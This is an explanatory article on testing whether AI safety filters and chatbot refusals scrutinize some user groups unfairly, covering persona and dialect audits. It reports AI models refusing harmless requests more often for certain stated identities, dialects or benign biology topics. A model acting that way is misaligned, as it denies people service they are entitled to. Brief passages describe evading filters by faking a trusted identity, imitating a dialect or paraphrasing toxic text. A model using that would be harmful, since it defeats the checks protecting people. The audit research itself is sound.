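# Testing whether AI safety filters and refusals scrutinize some user groups unfairly

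## What safety filters decide and what unfair scrutiny would mean

A safety filter is any mechanism an AI provider uses to restrict a request or a user to prevent misuse. The term covers a chatbot's own refusal to answer, separate software that blocks a request or a reply, and penalties against an account. Providers run filters because a model that helps a student with toxicology could also help a poisoner. Filters let some misuse through and stop some people who meant no harm. Scrutiny is unfair when filters restrict some groups of users, such as speakers of a dialect or members of a religion, more heavily than those groups' actual misuse warrants. Economists and statisticians have long studied a similar problem, whether police search drivers of some races on weaker evidence than drivers of other races, and most of the tests for filters come from that work.

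### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a graduate student working on antidotes asks Claude Fable 5.1, a recent Anthropic model, how small changes to a toxin affect how it binds to its target.

The model itself may decline a request. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution and human feedback to recognize harmful requests, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI similarly trains its models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help stealing credentials, according to its *Trusted access for cyber*. When the model refuses, the student loses the answer and the time it takes to rephrase. A refusal may not look like one. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users' stated profiles and dialects, treats a pedantic request for clarification as equivalent to a hard block, because the user does not get the service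 in either case. That seems right, and an audit that counts only outright refusals will miss part of the burden.

A classifier may still flag a request that the model would answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks for a restricted task or when the model produces harmful output. They run on every request. They also check everything the model reads, including stored memory, search results and attached files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. So the student could trigger a classifier by attaching a PDF that contains a paragraph someone else wrote. OpenAI applies an additional check to some requests to GPT-5.6. The user waits, then sees either the answer or a notice that the content can't be shown.

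When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic usually reruns it on Opus 5, a weaker model, and displays a notice of the switch. The conversation stays on Opus 5 until the user switches back, which may trigger the same classifier again because the original question is still in the conversation. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output appears, a policy it says disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges separately for Opus 5's answer.

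Providers also judge accounts. If an account sends many biology or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's systems identify as potentially risky, OpenAI can temporarily apply extra checks to all of the account's requests, whatever their subject. Further activity of that kind extends the period. OpenAI says a notice does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is working "account trust signals" into its classifiers, but does not list the signals. If a classifier misreads the way some people write, its errors can compound, because wrongly flagged requests lead to more checks, which can produce more wrong flags.

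Some penalties affect people who typed nothing suspicious. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a company builds on OpenAI's models without giving each end user an identifier, the whole company can lose access when its traffic crosses a threshold of suspicious activity. The limit lasts seven days unless OpenAI restores access sooner.

OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance to adjust, but continued violations can lead to permanent deactivation. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System trust reporting*. A wrongly banned user loses the service and perhaps some saved work, since Anthropic may restrict what banned users can export. The user can appeal, but Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* warns of longer waits than normal.

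Red flags in a user's activity can also trigger an identity check, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Anthropic asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and it does not accept scans, licences stored on a phone or temporary paper documents (*Identity verification on Claude*). OpenAI makes no exceptions to its own process (*Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*). Most people will lose a few minutes and some privacy, but someone whose only papers are temporary cannot pass Anthropic's check, even if the request that prompted it was harmless.

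### The analogy with police searches

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) provides the model of police behaviour that later tests rely on. After stopping a car, an officer estimates the probability that it holds contraband from what is visible, such as the driver's age, criminal record and apparent nervousness. The officer searches the car if that probability exceeds a threshold. In this model, discrimination means that officers apply a lower threshold to one race than to another.

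In a filter, a request corresponds to the stopped driver, a flag (any adverse decision, from a refusal to a mark against the account) to the search, and misuse confirmed by a proper review to the contraband. In *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) compiled data on more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 US states. Officers searched white drivers in 2.0% of stops, black drivers in 3.5% and Hispanic drivers in 3.8%. This gap alone could not establish that officers applied a lower bar for searching black and Hispanic drivers, because drivers' behaviour might differ between groups. Pierson and colleagues found evidence of a lower bar only after they also looked at how often searches turned up contraband. Similarly, a gap in flag rates between two groups of chatbot users cannot by itself establish that a filter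 applies a lower bar for flagging one group, because the groups' behaviour might differ.

The analogy is imperfect in several ways, some of which make auditing easier. Police choose whom to stop, so a study of stops needs an outside estimate of who was on the road. Pierson and colleagues used the driving-age population from the census, which doesn't account for how much or how carefully people drive. A filter screens every request, so the provider can count them all, flagged or not. This largely solves the problem of the missing denominator, provided that the provider keeps the records and can tell which group each user belongs to.

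Police officers each rely on their own hunches, so Simoiu and colleagues had to assume that all officers in a department apply the same threshold to drivers of a given race. They also had to infer both the thresholds and the probabilities, since officers record neither. The same-threshold assumption is almost literally true for a classifier, and the system can store its score for each request. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an investigator can rerun an algorithm with one feature of the case changed, which is impossible with a human being. But they say the law must require firms to keep the algorithm's components, including its training data, and open them to examination. Without such rules, they think, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. An outsider testing a commercial filter today usually sees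 the decision but not the score. A provider may also run several classifiers at once and add human review, so a decision may not come from a single decision-maker.

However, a classifier that misreads a turn of phrase does so whenever anyone uses it, while a prejudiced police officer affects only the drivers on one stretch of road. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same people, and found that shared training data reliably made this worse. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that this kind of uniformity excludes more people. Their main example is hiring, where a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of candidates without one, whether employers share one algorithm or use many. This argument applies less well to filters, because providers do not give out a fixed number of answers. Filters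 are more like a system that admits everyone above a set score, and there Hedden and Raghavan accept that a person has better chances with many different algorithms than with one. A user whom Claude blocks can try ChatGPT, but this helps less the more the two companies' filters have in common. Hedden and Raghavan also note that bias may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses a single algorithm.

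A search usually shows whether the suspicion was right, because the officer either finds drugs or doesn't. A flag doesn't show whether a request was misuse. After the filter blocks the student's question about toxins, someone still has to decide whether it was misuse, and every test that relies on confirmed misuse depends on such decisions.

### Notation and four rates

The notation follows *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), with small changes. *G* is the user's group. *D* is the filter's decision, which is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. *Y* is the truth about the request, which is 1 for misuse and 0 for a benign request. *R* is the risk, the probability that *Y* = 1 given everything the filter can see. The filter flags a request when *R* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. If groups face different thresholds, *t* has a subscript for the group. A real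 classifier's score only approximates *R*, sometimes badly.

A sensible risk threshold for flagging requests can be very low. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of how a team at Facebook audits automated decisions, derives the threshold from the harm that errors do. If a missed case of misuse is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a request with risk *R* has an expected harm of 1 − *R*, and letting it pass has an expected harm of *cR*. Flagging does less expected harm once *R* exceeds 1/(1 + *c*), which is 20% when *c* = 4. A provider that considers one missed weapons request as bad as 99 blocked innocent ones should flag from a risk of 1%. Most of the people it flags may then be innocent by design, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the filter is unfair.

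Four rates describe what a filter does to a group:

- The **flag rate** is the share of the group's requests that the filter flags, Pr(*D* = 1 | *G*).
- The **hit rate** is the share of the group's flags that turn out to be misuse, Pr(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G*).
- The **base rate** is the share of all the group's requests, flagged or not, that are misuse, Pr(*Y* = 1 | *G*).
- The **false positive rate** is the share of the group's benign requests that the filter flags, Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G*).

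Here are invented counts for two groups that send 1,000 requests each. The example has much more misuse than one would expect in ordinary traffic, to keep the numbers readable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, flagged | 35 | 55 |
| Benign, flagged | 65 | 145 |
| Misuse, not flagged | 9 | 8 |
| Benign, not flagged | 891 | 792 |
| **Flag rate** | 100/1,000 = 10% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| **Hit rate** | 35/100 = 35% | 55/200 = 27.5% |
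| **Base rate** | 44/1,000 = 4.4% | 63/1,000 = 6.3% |
| **False positive rate** | 65/956 = 6.8% | 145/937 = 15.5% |

The hit rate, the share of flags that are correct, is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, the share of benign requests that are flagged. In group A, 65% of flags are mistakes, so the hit rate is 35%, but the false positive rate is only 6.8%.

### Three complaints

Members of group B look badly treated on every line, and they might make any of three complaints: the filter flags them on weaker evidence, meaning that their threshold is lower; it is less accurate for them; or it flags their innocent members more often. One of these complaints can be true when another is false, though people tend to conflate them.

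A filter with a single threshold could have produced the counts above. Suppose it sorts requests into three levels of risk, 1%, 20% and 50%, and flags anything at 10% or more. Group A has 900 requests at the lowest level, 50 in the middle and 50 at the top. Group B has 800, 150 and 50. These numbers reproduce the table exactly. Because the threshold is 10% for both groups, the filter doesn't flag group B on weaker evidence, even though group B has the higher flag rate and the lower hit rate. The complaint about innocent members still holds, because a benign request from group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one from group A.

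A filter can be inaccurate in two ways. It may have too little information to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. Group B has three times as many requests in the ambiguous middle level, and better information might show that many of them are harmless. Or the same score may correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A court that detained everyone with a score of seven or higher would be applying a lower risk threshold to women than to men, even if nobody intended it. A classifier that scored a dialect as hostile would do the same to its speakers. Inaccuracy can therefore produce unequal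 thresholds, but it doesn't always.

Each complaint needs its own test. To find out whether one group faces a lower threshold, an auditor has to estimate the threshold, or examine cases at the cut-off if the scores are available. Comparing hit rates gives only a first indication. To check whether a score means the same thing for everyone, the auditor compares the share of misuse among requests with equal scores, which requires a reviewed sample of both flagged and unflagged requests. To measure the burden on innocent members of each group, the auditor takes a sample of requests known to be benign and counts how many the filter flagged. This doesn't require scores, but a slow reply and a lost account count equally unless the auditor separates the stages.

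The rules themselves may also place a heavier burden on some groups. Bakalar and colleagues distinguish the fairness of a policy from the fairness of its implementation. Anthropic calls its blocks on Fable 5.1 "intentionally broad", and a biologist will meet them more often than a poet even if the classifiers work as planned. Counting flags can't settle whether a provider owes its users equal thresholds or equal burdens, because that is a dispute about values.

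### The group that asks and the group asked about

Studies of "bias in refusals" often measure different things. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) distinguish "first-person" fairness, toward the user, from "third-person" fairness, toward people whom a system ranks or judges, such as job applicants. Bakalar and colleagues similarly point out that, for bullying on social media, an audit can compare the groups who write the posts or the groups the posts target, and these may be different people.

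A high refusal rate protects a group when the refused prompts ask for toxic content about it, but disadvantages the group's members when they are the ones asking. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refuse to write toxic content about some demographic groups more readily than about others. In that case, the neglected groups are the ones with too few refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured the same kind of gap. The model Airavata complied with 8.99% of harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any model audited.

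The two can occur in the same conversation. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* also found that naming a demographic group can trigger a refusal even when the prompt is harmless. People presumably ask about their own religion or disability more often than strangers do, so a filter that tends to refuse harmless prompts containing the word "Muslim" probably turns away many Muslims. An experiment that varies only the topic cannot show how many, because it contains no information about who was asking. In the notation above, *G* always means the group that asks.

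## Comparing refusals when only the stated identity of the user changes

The simplest audit compares how often a filter flags each group. This is a benchmark test, like comparing police search rates by race. The auditor needs only the filter's decisions and a group label for each user, and doesn't have to decide which requests were misuse. However, omitted variables can bias the comparison, because groups may differ in something that affects the flag rate and that the auditor has left out, most likely what they ask for.

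Suppose a filter flags 20% of biology requests and 1% of all others, regardless of who sends them. If biology makes up 5% of group A's requests and 15% of group B's, the filter flags 1.95% of group A's requests and 3.85% of group B's. Group B's rate is almost twice as high, even though the filter would treat any given request the same way from either group.

An auditor who knows each request's topic can compare biology requests only with other biology requests, and in this example the gap disappears. Real requests are harder to match. Even within biology, one group may ask mostly about viruses and the other about ferns, and no list of topics is detailed enough to rule out every such difference. Adjustment can also hide part of the unfairness, for example if the auditor compares only users with equal numbers of past warnings and the filter issued those warnings unfairly.

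A paired-prompt test gets around this by making the requests identical. The auditor sends the same text several times and changes only who the user appears to be, usually by putting a sentence or a short biography in front of it. If *x* is the text of a request, the test estimates

Pr(*D* = 1 | *x*, B) − Pr(*D* = 1 | *x*, A)

and averages this difference over many requests. Differences in what the groups ask can't explain the result, because there are none.

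### Designing the experiment

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They had another model write 45 requests for restricted information and 60 for political arguments, with the political requests split evenly between left-leaning and right-leaning. They kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some trial personas but not for all. This is sensible, since a request that the model always or never refuses cannot reveal a gap between groups, but the resulting refusal rates describe borderline requests and are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Every refusal of a benign request is an error, but when requests aren't benign, a gap may mean that the filter is too lenient with one group.

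Identity statements can differ in more than the identity being tested. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write five introductions for each group. The Asian-American and Hispanic personas always named the country their family came from, while the Black and White ones often didn't. To see how much such accidental differences mattered, the researchers generated a second set of personas for both Black and White users. Sets of the same race fared about equally on political requests but differed significantly on requests for restricted information. The study's gaps by race, age and gender on restricted information could therefore partly reflect which five introductions the model happened to write, so they deserve less confidence than the political results.

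A better design changes one detail at a time. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) combined five traits (ideology, race, gender, age and education) into 2,700 user profiles, so that conservative profiles, for example, were not also older or less educated than liberal ones.

The wording of the request needs to vary too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used nine wordings of each task. Three were free-form, letting the model explain its answer, and six allowed only a label. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, Google's Gemma2-9B refused 39.65% of the free-form prompts but only 13.18% of all prompts. Free-form prompts made up about a third of the total, so nearly all of the refusals came from them. An audit that used only one wording could have found many refusals or almost none, depending on the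 wording chosen.

A model can give different answers to the same request. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a study of image editing, repeated identical requests five times and found that GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied, while Gemini was more consistent. An auditor who collects only one reply per identity could therefore mistake chance for bias. Setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did, makes replies more repeatable, but they may not match what users get.

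How an auditor counts repeated runs can change the main result. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, the same questionnaire three times for each of 627 personas. The model refused between 52 and 64 personas in each run, 107 in at least one run and 17 in all three. The share of all replies that are refusals is a safer measure than the number of personas refused at least once or every time.

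The order of requests matters when a provider also judges the account sending them. If an auditor sends all of group A's requests and then all of group B's, the account may trigger extra checks halfway through, and the auditor would wrongly attribute their effects to group B's identity. Shuffling the requests prevents this mistake.

### Recognizing a refusal

Many audits count refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I can't", but a small difference in punctuation can distort the count. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked models what to do in situations such as a request for housing assistance, and varied the nationality and mental health of the person concerned. Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. But 20 of the refusals about North Koreans used a curly apostrophe in "can't". A search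 for the straight apostrophe missed those 20, which lowered the ratio to 1.15.

Keyword searches also miss replies that avoid a request without openly refusing it. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 gave teenage personas the fewest stock refusals but often steered them to another subject. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o judge whether each reply did what the user had asked. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite initially refused only 5.4% of the survey questions that followed a user's biography. Yet even after retries, only 59% of these prompts had produced a usable rating. In most of the remaining cases, the model wrote an overview of the issue without choosing an answer. Such non-answers were more common for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%).

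Phrase searches can also overcount refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' list of refusal phrases included "no," at the start of a reply, which may be an ordinary answer to a question, and they did not check the labels by hand. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* was more careful. Two outside annotators labelled 500 replies as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the automatic labels agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of about 92%.

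Some audits discard refusals before measuring bias in the remaining text. Kashif and colleagues show why this is a mistake, but they also found that including refusals doesn't help, because most of the tools they tried either rated a courteous refusal as unbiased or flagged nearly everything. Including refusals therefore tended to make the group that the model refused more often look better treated. The researchers recommend reporting refusal rates separately for each group, with a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

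### Testing whether a gap is due to chance

Because the requests come in pairs, the statistical analysis should compare the responses within each pair. For example, suppose 1,000 requests are each sent once as group A and once as group B, and the model refuses 200 of them both times, 30 only for group B and 12 only for group A. The refusal rates are 23.0% for group B and 21.2% for group A, and the difference would not be statistically significant in a standard comparison of two percentages.

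McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses only the 42 requests that had different outcomes for the two groups. If identity made no difference, these should split about evenly. They split 30 to 12, which gives a test statistic of (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided less than 1% of the time, so the gap is probably real, though small.

Repeated sampling can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If an audit collects 100 replies to each of ten requests, one odd request can account for 100 of the 1,000 replies, so the replies can't be treated as independent. Kashif and colleagues accounted for this with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of random resamples of the data. They resampled whole prompts and kept all the replies to each prompt together. Audits that compare many groups also need a stricter threshold for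 significance. Fifteen personas make 105 possible pairs, and at the usual 5% level about five of those would look significant by chance.

### Results for earlier models

The largest gaps in Li and colleagues' test were on political requests. GPT-3.5 refused right-leaning requests 44% of the time for conservatives and 76% for liberals. For left-leaning requests, the rates were 68% and 40%. Averaged over both kinds of request, it refused the two groups about equally often (56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals). It refused more often when users asked for the other side's arguments, as a student preparing for a debate might. Stated ideology made no significant difference to how often it refused requests for restricted information.

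Football fandom also affected refusals. GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than fans of any other team in all three categories of request. It refused them more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans by 5 percentage points for restricted information, 7 for right-leaning requests and 10 for left-leaning ones. Chance may explain the Chargers' position, since some team has to come last and each had only a handful of introductions. The more conservative a team's real fan base, the more closely GPT-3.5's refusals of its fans resembled its refusals of declared conservatives (a correlation of 0.42). A user may therefore reveal a political identity to the model without mentioning politics.

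*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested models with and without a user biography on harmless multiple-choice questions, many from science exams, so any refusal was an error. The 2024 version of Claude Opus refused 3.61% of questions without a biography and 10.9% when the user was a foreigner with little education. The rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners, so the large increase appeared only when the two traits were combined. In one case, Claude declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation occurs and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase.

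The village biography is written in broken English, though, so Claude may have reacted to the language and not to the stated background. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also counted every reply that chose no option as a refusal. Some of those replies look like confusion, because Claude answered as if it were the villager and explained that people in "my village" did not worry about investment.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested how much identity affects false refusals compared with other factors, using 16 downloadable models, 15 personas and three tasks. False refusals averaged 14.68% when the models judged offensiveness, 5.64% when they judged politeness and 1.37% when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. The choice of model explained the most variation in false refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

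The average refusal rate of 14.68% depends heavily on two old models. Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B refused 76.54% and 87.36% of the offensiveness prompts, and without them the average is about 5%. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less, and Llama3.2-3B almost never did (0.10%). Gemma's rate rose from 0.19% for the original 7B model to 13.18% for Gemma2-9B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. That is a fair warning against generalizing from one model, but a large gap between personas in one model still affects the people who use it, even if the average gap across all 16 models is small.

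Sharma and colleagues asked six models to complete a questionnaire on abortion stigma as women of different backgrounds. Five of them, including GPT-5.4, never refused. Llama-3.1-8B refused at least once for 61.2% of personas who had not finished high school and 4.2% of those with some college. By race, the figure was 8.1% for White personas, 17.6% for Black personas and 75.0% for those listed as "Other", a group of only 40. By age, it was 60.0% for ages 15 to 18 and 6.6% for ages 19 to 24.

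Age and education overlap, since few of the teenage personas had any college education. But age can't explain most of the education gap, because the published counts imply that the model refused at least 36% of personas with a high-school education or less even when teenagers are excluded. Refusals also don't simply fall as education rises, since the rate for college graduates was 17.3%.

### Current models

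Macmillan-Scott and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on commercial models. They put a user's biography in front of questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Three models refused conservative users more often than liberal ones on the first attempt:

| Model | Liberal user | Neutral user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
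| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the time overall, and no trait made a difference of more than 5 percentage points. The effect of race varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most often (43%), while Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused White users most often.

So some current models still refuse unequally. But these survey questions ask for the model's opinion, so refusing to rate abortion policy on a five-point scale doesn't prevent misuse. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the abortion questions, which looks more like avoidance of politics than suspicion of the user. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite are also their makers' smaller models.

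None of these studies varied the user's identity on misuse-like requests to the strongest current models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and results for one model are a poor guide to another. *RefusalBench* (2026), which did not vary identity, found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of benign biology prompts, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused none. A model that refuses nothing treats all user groups the same in this respect, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refuse often enough that their refusal rates could differ substantially between groups.

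### A user, a role or a subject

Only some studies of "persona bias" vary the user's identity; others assign an identity to the model. "I am a Muslim woman" describes the user, while "You are a Muslim woman" gives the model a role to play. Sharma and colleagues assigned roles to the model, and some of Llama's refusals included the explanation that the prompt involved a minor. A model that refuses to play a 15-year-old discussing her abortion might still help a 15-year-old user who asks about one. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, likewise told four Chinese models to speak exactly like an assigned character and then to say something, often something negative, about a social group. They found that refusals varied with the character's gender, but the models may have been refusing to impersonate the character.

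Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models how a given person would judge a text, for example whether "a Black person" would call it offensive. A model that declines may be declining to speak for a whole race. The results fit this reading, because Black personas drew the most refusals but White personas came second, well ahead of Muslim and transgender ones. A filter that scrutinized minority users more heavily would be unlikely to produce that order.

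A prompt may also name a group as the subject of the request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* inserted 41 groups into 800 templates for harmful text, such as a request for stereotypes about Mexican or French people. The models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim and least often when the target was Taoist. A high refusal rate here protects the group. The prompts don't identify the user, so the study can't show whether Jewish or Muslim users are refused more often. The same is true of the North Koreans in Kashif and colleagues' prompts.

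### From a refusal gap to unfair scrutiny

A well-run paired-prompt test shows only that adding the tested identity statement to the tested requests changed how often the tested model refused. Concluding that a filter scrutinizes real members of a group unfairly requires several further steps.

Real users seldom introduce themselves with a biography. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their personas are GPT-3.5's own archetypes, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that theirs may exaggerate the effect. Chatbots that remember past conversations make the setup less artificial, because the model may already have a user's job or religion on record when the request arrives. It will also respond to unstated cues, which can have a different effect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Gemma-3-12B refused far less often when dialect alone signalled a user's race than when a profile named it.

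A gap in refusal rates doesn't necessarily mean the filter applies a lower threshold to one group, because risk depends on all the information available to the filter, including the stated identity. A question about how to buy alcohol is riskier from a user who says he is 14 than from one who says he is 40, so a filter with one threshold for everyone could properly refuse only the first. A paired-prompt test contains no real misuse, because the auditor wrote every request. The auditor therefore can't use it to measure how often each group misuses the model or how often flags are right, or to determine whether a difference in treatment reflects a difference in risk.

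This defence is weak for race or religion. Many people would object to a filter that used either one, even if it slightly predicted misuse. A stated identity is also poor evidence of who is asking, because anyone can type a false one. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit these gaps by posing as a more trusted kind of user. A filter that is more lenient toward a claimed identity burdens honest members of other groups and does little to stop people who lie about theirs.

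The paired-prompt test can also miss an unfair burden. A filter that wrongly blocks harmless questions containing the word "Muslim" will block them whether the user claims to be Muslim or Christian, so it passes the test even if the burden falls mainly on Muslims. The benchmark test would detect that burden because it preserves differences in what people ask. An auditor who finds a gap in flag rates but none in the paired-prompt test should next examine the topics and phrases that are more common in the flagged group's questions.

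## How safety classifiers treat dialects and languages

Many people's writing hints at where they come from. An auditor can test how a filter responds to this by rewriting a request in another dialect or language while keeping its meaning fixed. This is harder than adding a one-line biography because most of the words change. If the filter flags the new version, the cause may be the dialect, an accidental change of meaning, or text unlike anything in the filter's training data.

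### Why the form of a message can trigger a filter

A classifier learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and it will use any feature that separates the two, even one unrelated to harm. If spellings such as "gettin'" and "sittin'" occur mostly in the unsafe examples, the classifier will rate any text that contains them as more likely to be unsafe, even a recipe. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes a hate-speech dataset in which a single author wrote most of the racist tweets. A classifier trained on it might learn to recognize that author's habits rather than racism. Human labels add to the bias when annotators rate a dialect as ruder than its speakers would.

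Scarce training examples are another cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, where automated quality and toxicity filters remove much of it. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested the effect of scarcity by training the same small classifier on different mixtures of standard American English and five other dialects. When the training data contained only standard English, the false positive rate for the other dialects differed from the standard English rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. With 0.5% of the data in dialect, the difference was 5.2 points, and with 1% it almost vanished.

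That would be an easy fix, but it may not work so well in practice. Results varied widely between training runs. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and its imitation of a dialect is probably more uniform than real people's writing.

Some words are insults in one dialect and neutral or friendly in another. Members of a group may use a reclaimed slur among themselves, and a classifier that has learned only the hostile use will flag them for it. Ordinary slang can also cause problems. One of Kim and colleagues' prompts described a boy on a skateboard doing a "dynamic jump trick", which became "a sick jump trick and stuff" in the African American English version. One filter's toxicity score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Other words changed as well, so "sick" may not have caused the increase, but a filter could easily misread it.

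Unusual spelling can affect a safety filter's judgment because language models split text into short pieces before processing it. A familiar word may be a single piece, while "likkle gyal siddung" (Jamaican English for a little girl sitting down) breaks into fragments that appeared mostly in other contexts in the model's training data. These fragments may resemble something harmful, or they may keep the filter from recognizing a harmful word.

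### Matching texts across dialects

Kim and colleagues started with 4,616 image-generation prompts in standard American English. Of these, 2,216 were toxic and came from a benchmark, and 2,400 were benign and based on photo captions. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in African American English, Chicano English (a variety associated with Mexican Americans), colloquial Singapore English, Indian English and Jamaican English. The model refused to rewrite some toxic prompts, so the researchers kept only those it rewrote in all five dialects. This makes the dialects comparable but may exclude the most extreme prompts.

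To check that the meaning had survived, a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated every dialect prompt back into standard English. The results differed negligibly from the originals on two measures of toxicity and one of meaning. Back-translation is good at catching lost or added content but less good at catching odd wording, because a capable translator will turn "sick" back into "impressive".

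A second check used CLIP, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. The toxic prompts stayed close to the originals, with similarity scores from 0.70 to 0.97, compared with 0.41 for two different prompts from the same category. The evidence for the benign prompts is weaker, since the Chicano English versions scored 0.61, barely above the 0.56 for two different prompts. CLIP may handle dialect badly, so a low score doesn't prove that the meaning changed. But Chicano English also produced the largest gap in the audit, and no native speakers wrote or verified the prompts.

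Rewriting can change a filter's decision even when the dialect stays the same. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase comments that moderation services had labelled unsafe. Three of the four services tested then passed most of the Reddit comments as safe. But the researchers read 100 harmful Reddit comments after paraphrasing and found that only 16 had become harmless. A dialect audit should therefore have the model that writes the dialect versions also rewrite each prompt in standard English, to measure how much the rewriting contributes.

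### Results for five English dialects

Kim and colleagues tested three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier. LatentGuard flags a prompt if its numerical representation is close to that of a known harmful concept. OpenAI's Moderation API is a commercial service that scores text for several kinds of harm. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the share of benign prompts the filter flagged, and the second is the share of toxic prompts it missed.

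| Dialect | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% / 28.4% | 3.8% / 62.7% | 0.2% / 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% / 11.9% | 8.1% / 47.6% | 0.1% / 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% / 23.9% | 2.8% / 54.8% | 0.2% / 71.8% |
| Singapore | 21.3% / 25.9% | 8.6% / 58.1% | 0.3% / 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% / 30.6% | 1.3% / 65.4% | 0.2% / 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% / 26.8% | 6.5% / 58.3% | 0.2% / 74.6% |

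The filters erred in opposite directions. NSFW-T flagged benign prompts twice as often in African American English as in standard English, and nearly three times as often in Chicano English. OpenAI's service almost never flagged a benign prompt in any dialect, but it missed more toxic prompts in all five dialects than in standard English, though the difference for Indian English was not statistically significant. Testing only one of these filters would therefore mislead an auditor about how often safety filters falsely flag dialect speakers.

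LatentGuard caught 52% of toxic prompts in African American English and 37% in standard English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, a confusing term because the extra flags are correct. The filter is stricter toward African American English, but it misses many toxic prompts in both dialects, and more in standard English.

Results also vary by dialect. NSFW-T flagged benign Jamaican English prompts about half as often as benign standard English ones. Rewriting toxic prompts in Indian English barely affected how any filter handled them, perhaps because GPT-5.4 had changed the prompts so little (their CLIP similarity to the originals was 0.97).

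The two kinds of error also harm different people. A false flag burdens the person who typed the prompt, while a missed toxic prompt lets that person generate an image that may harm the people it depicts or those who see it. If a filter misses toxic prompts written in a dialect, people could also evade it by imitating that dialect.

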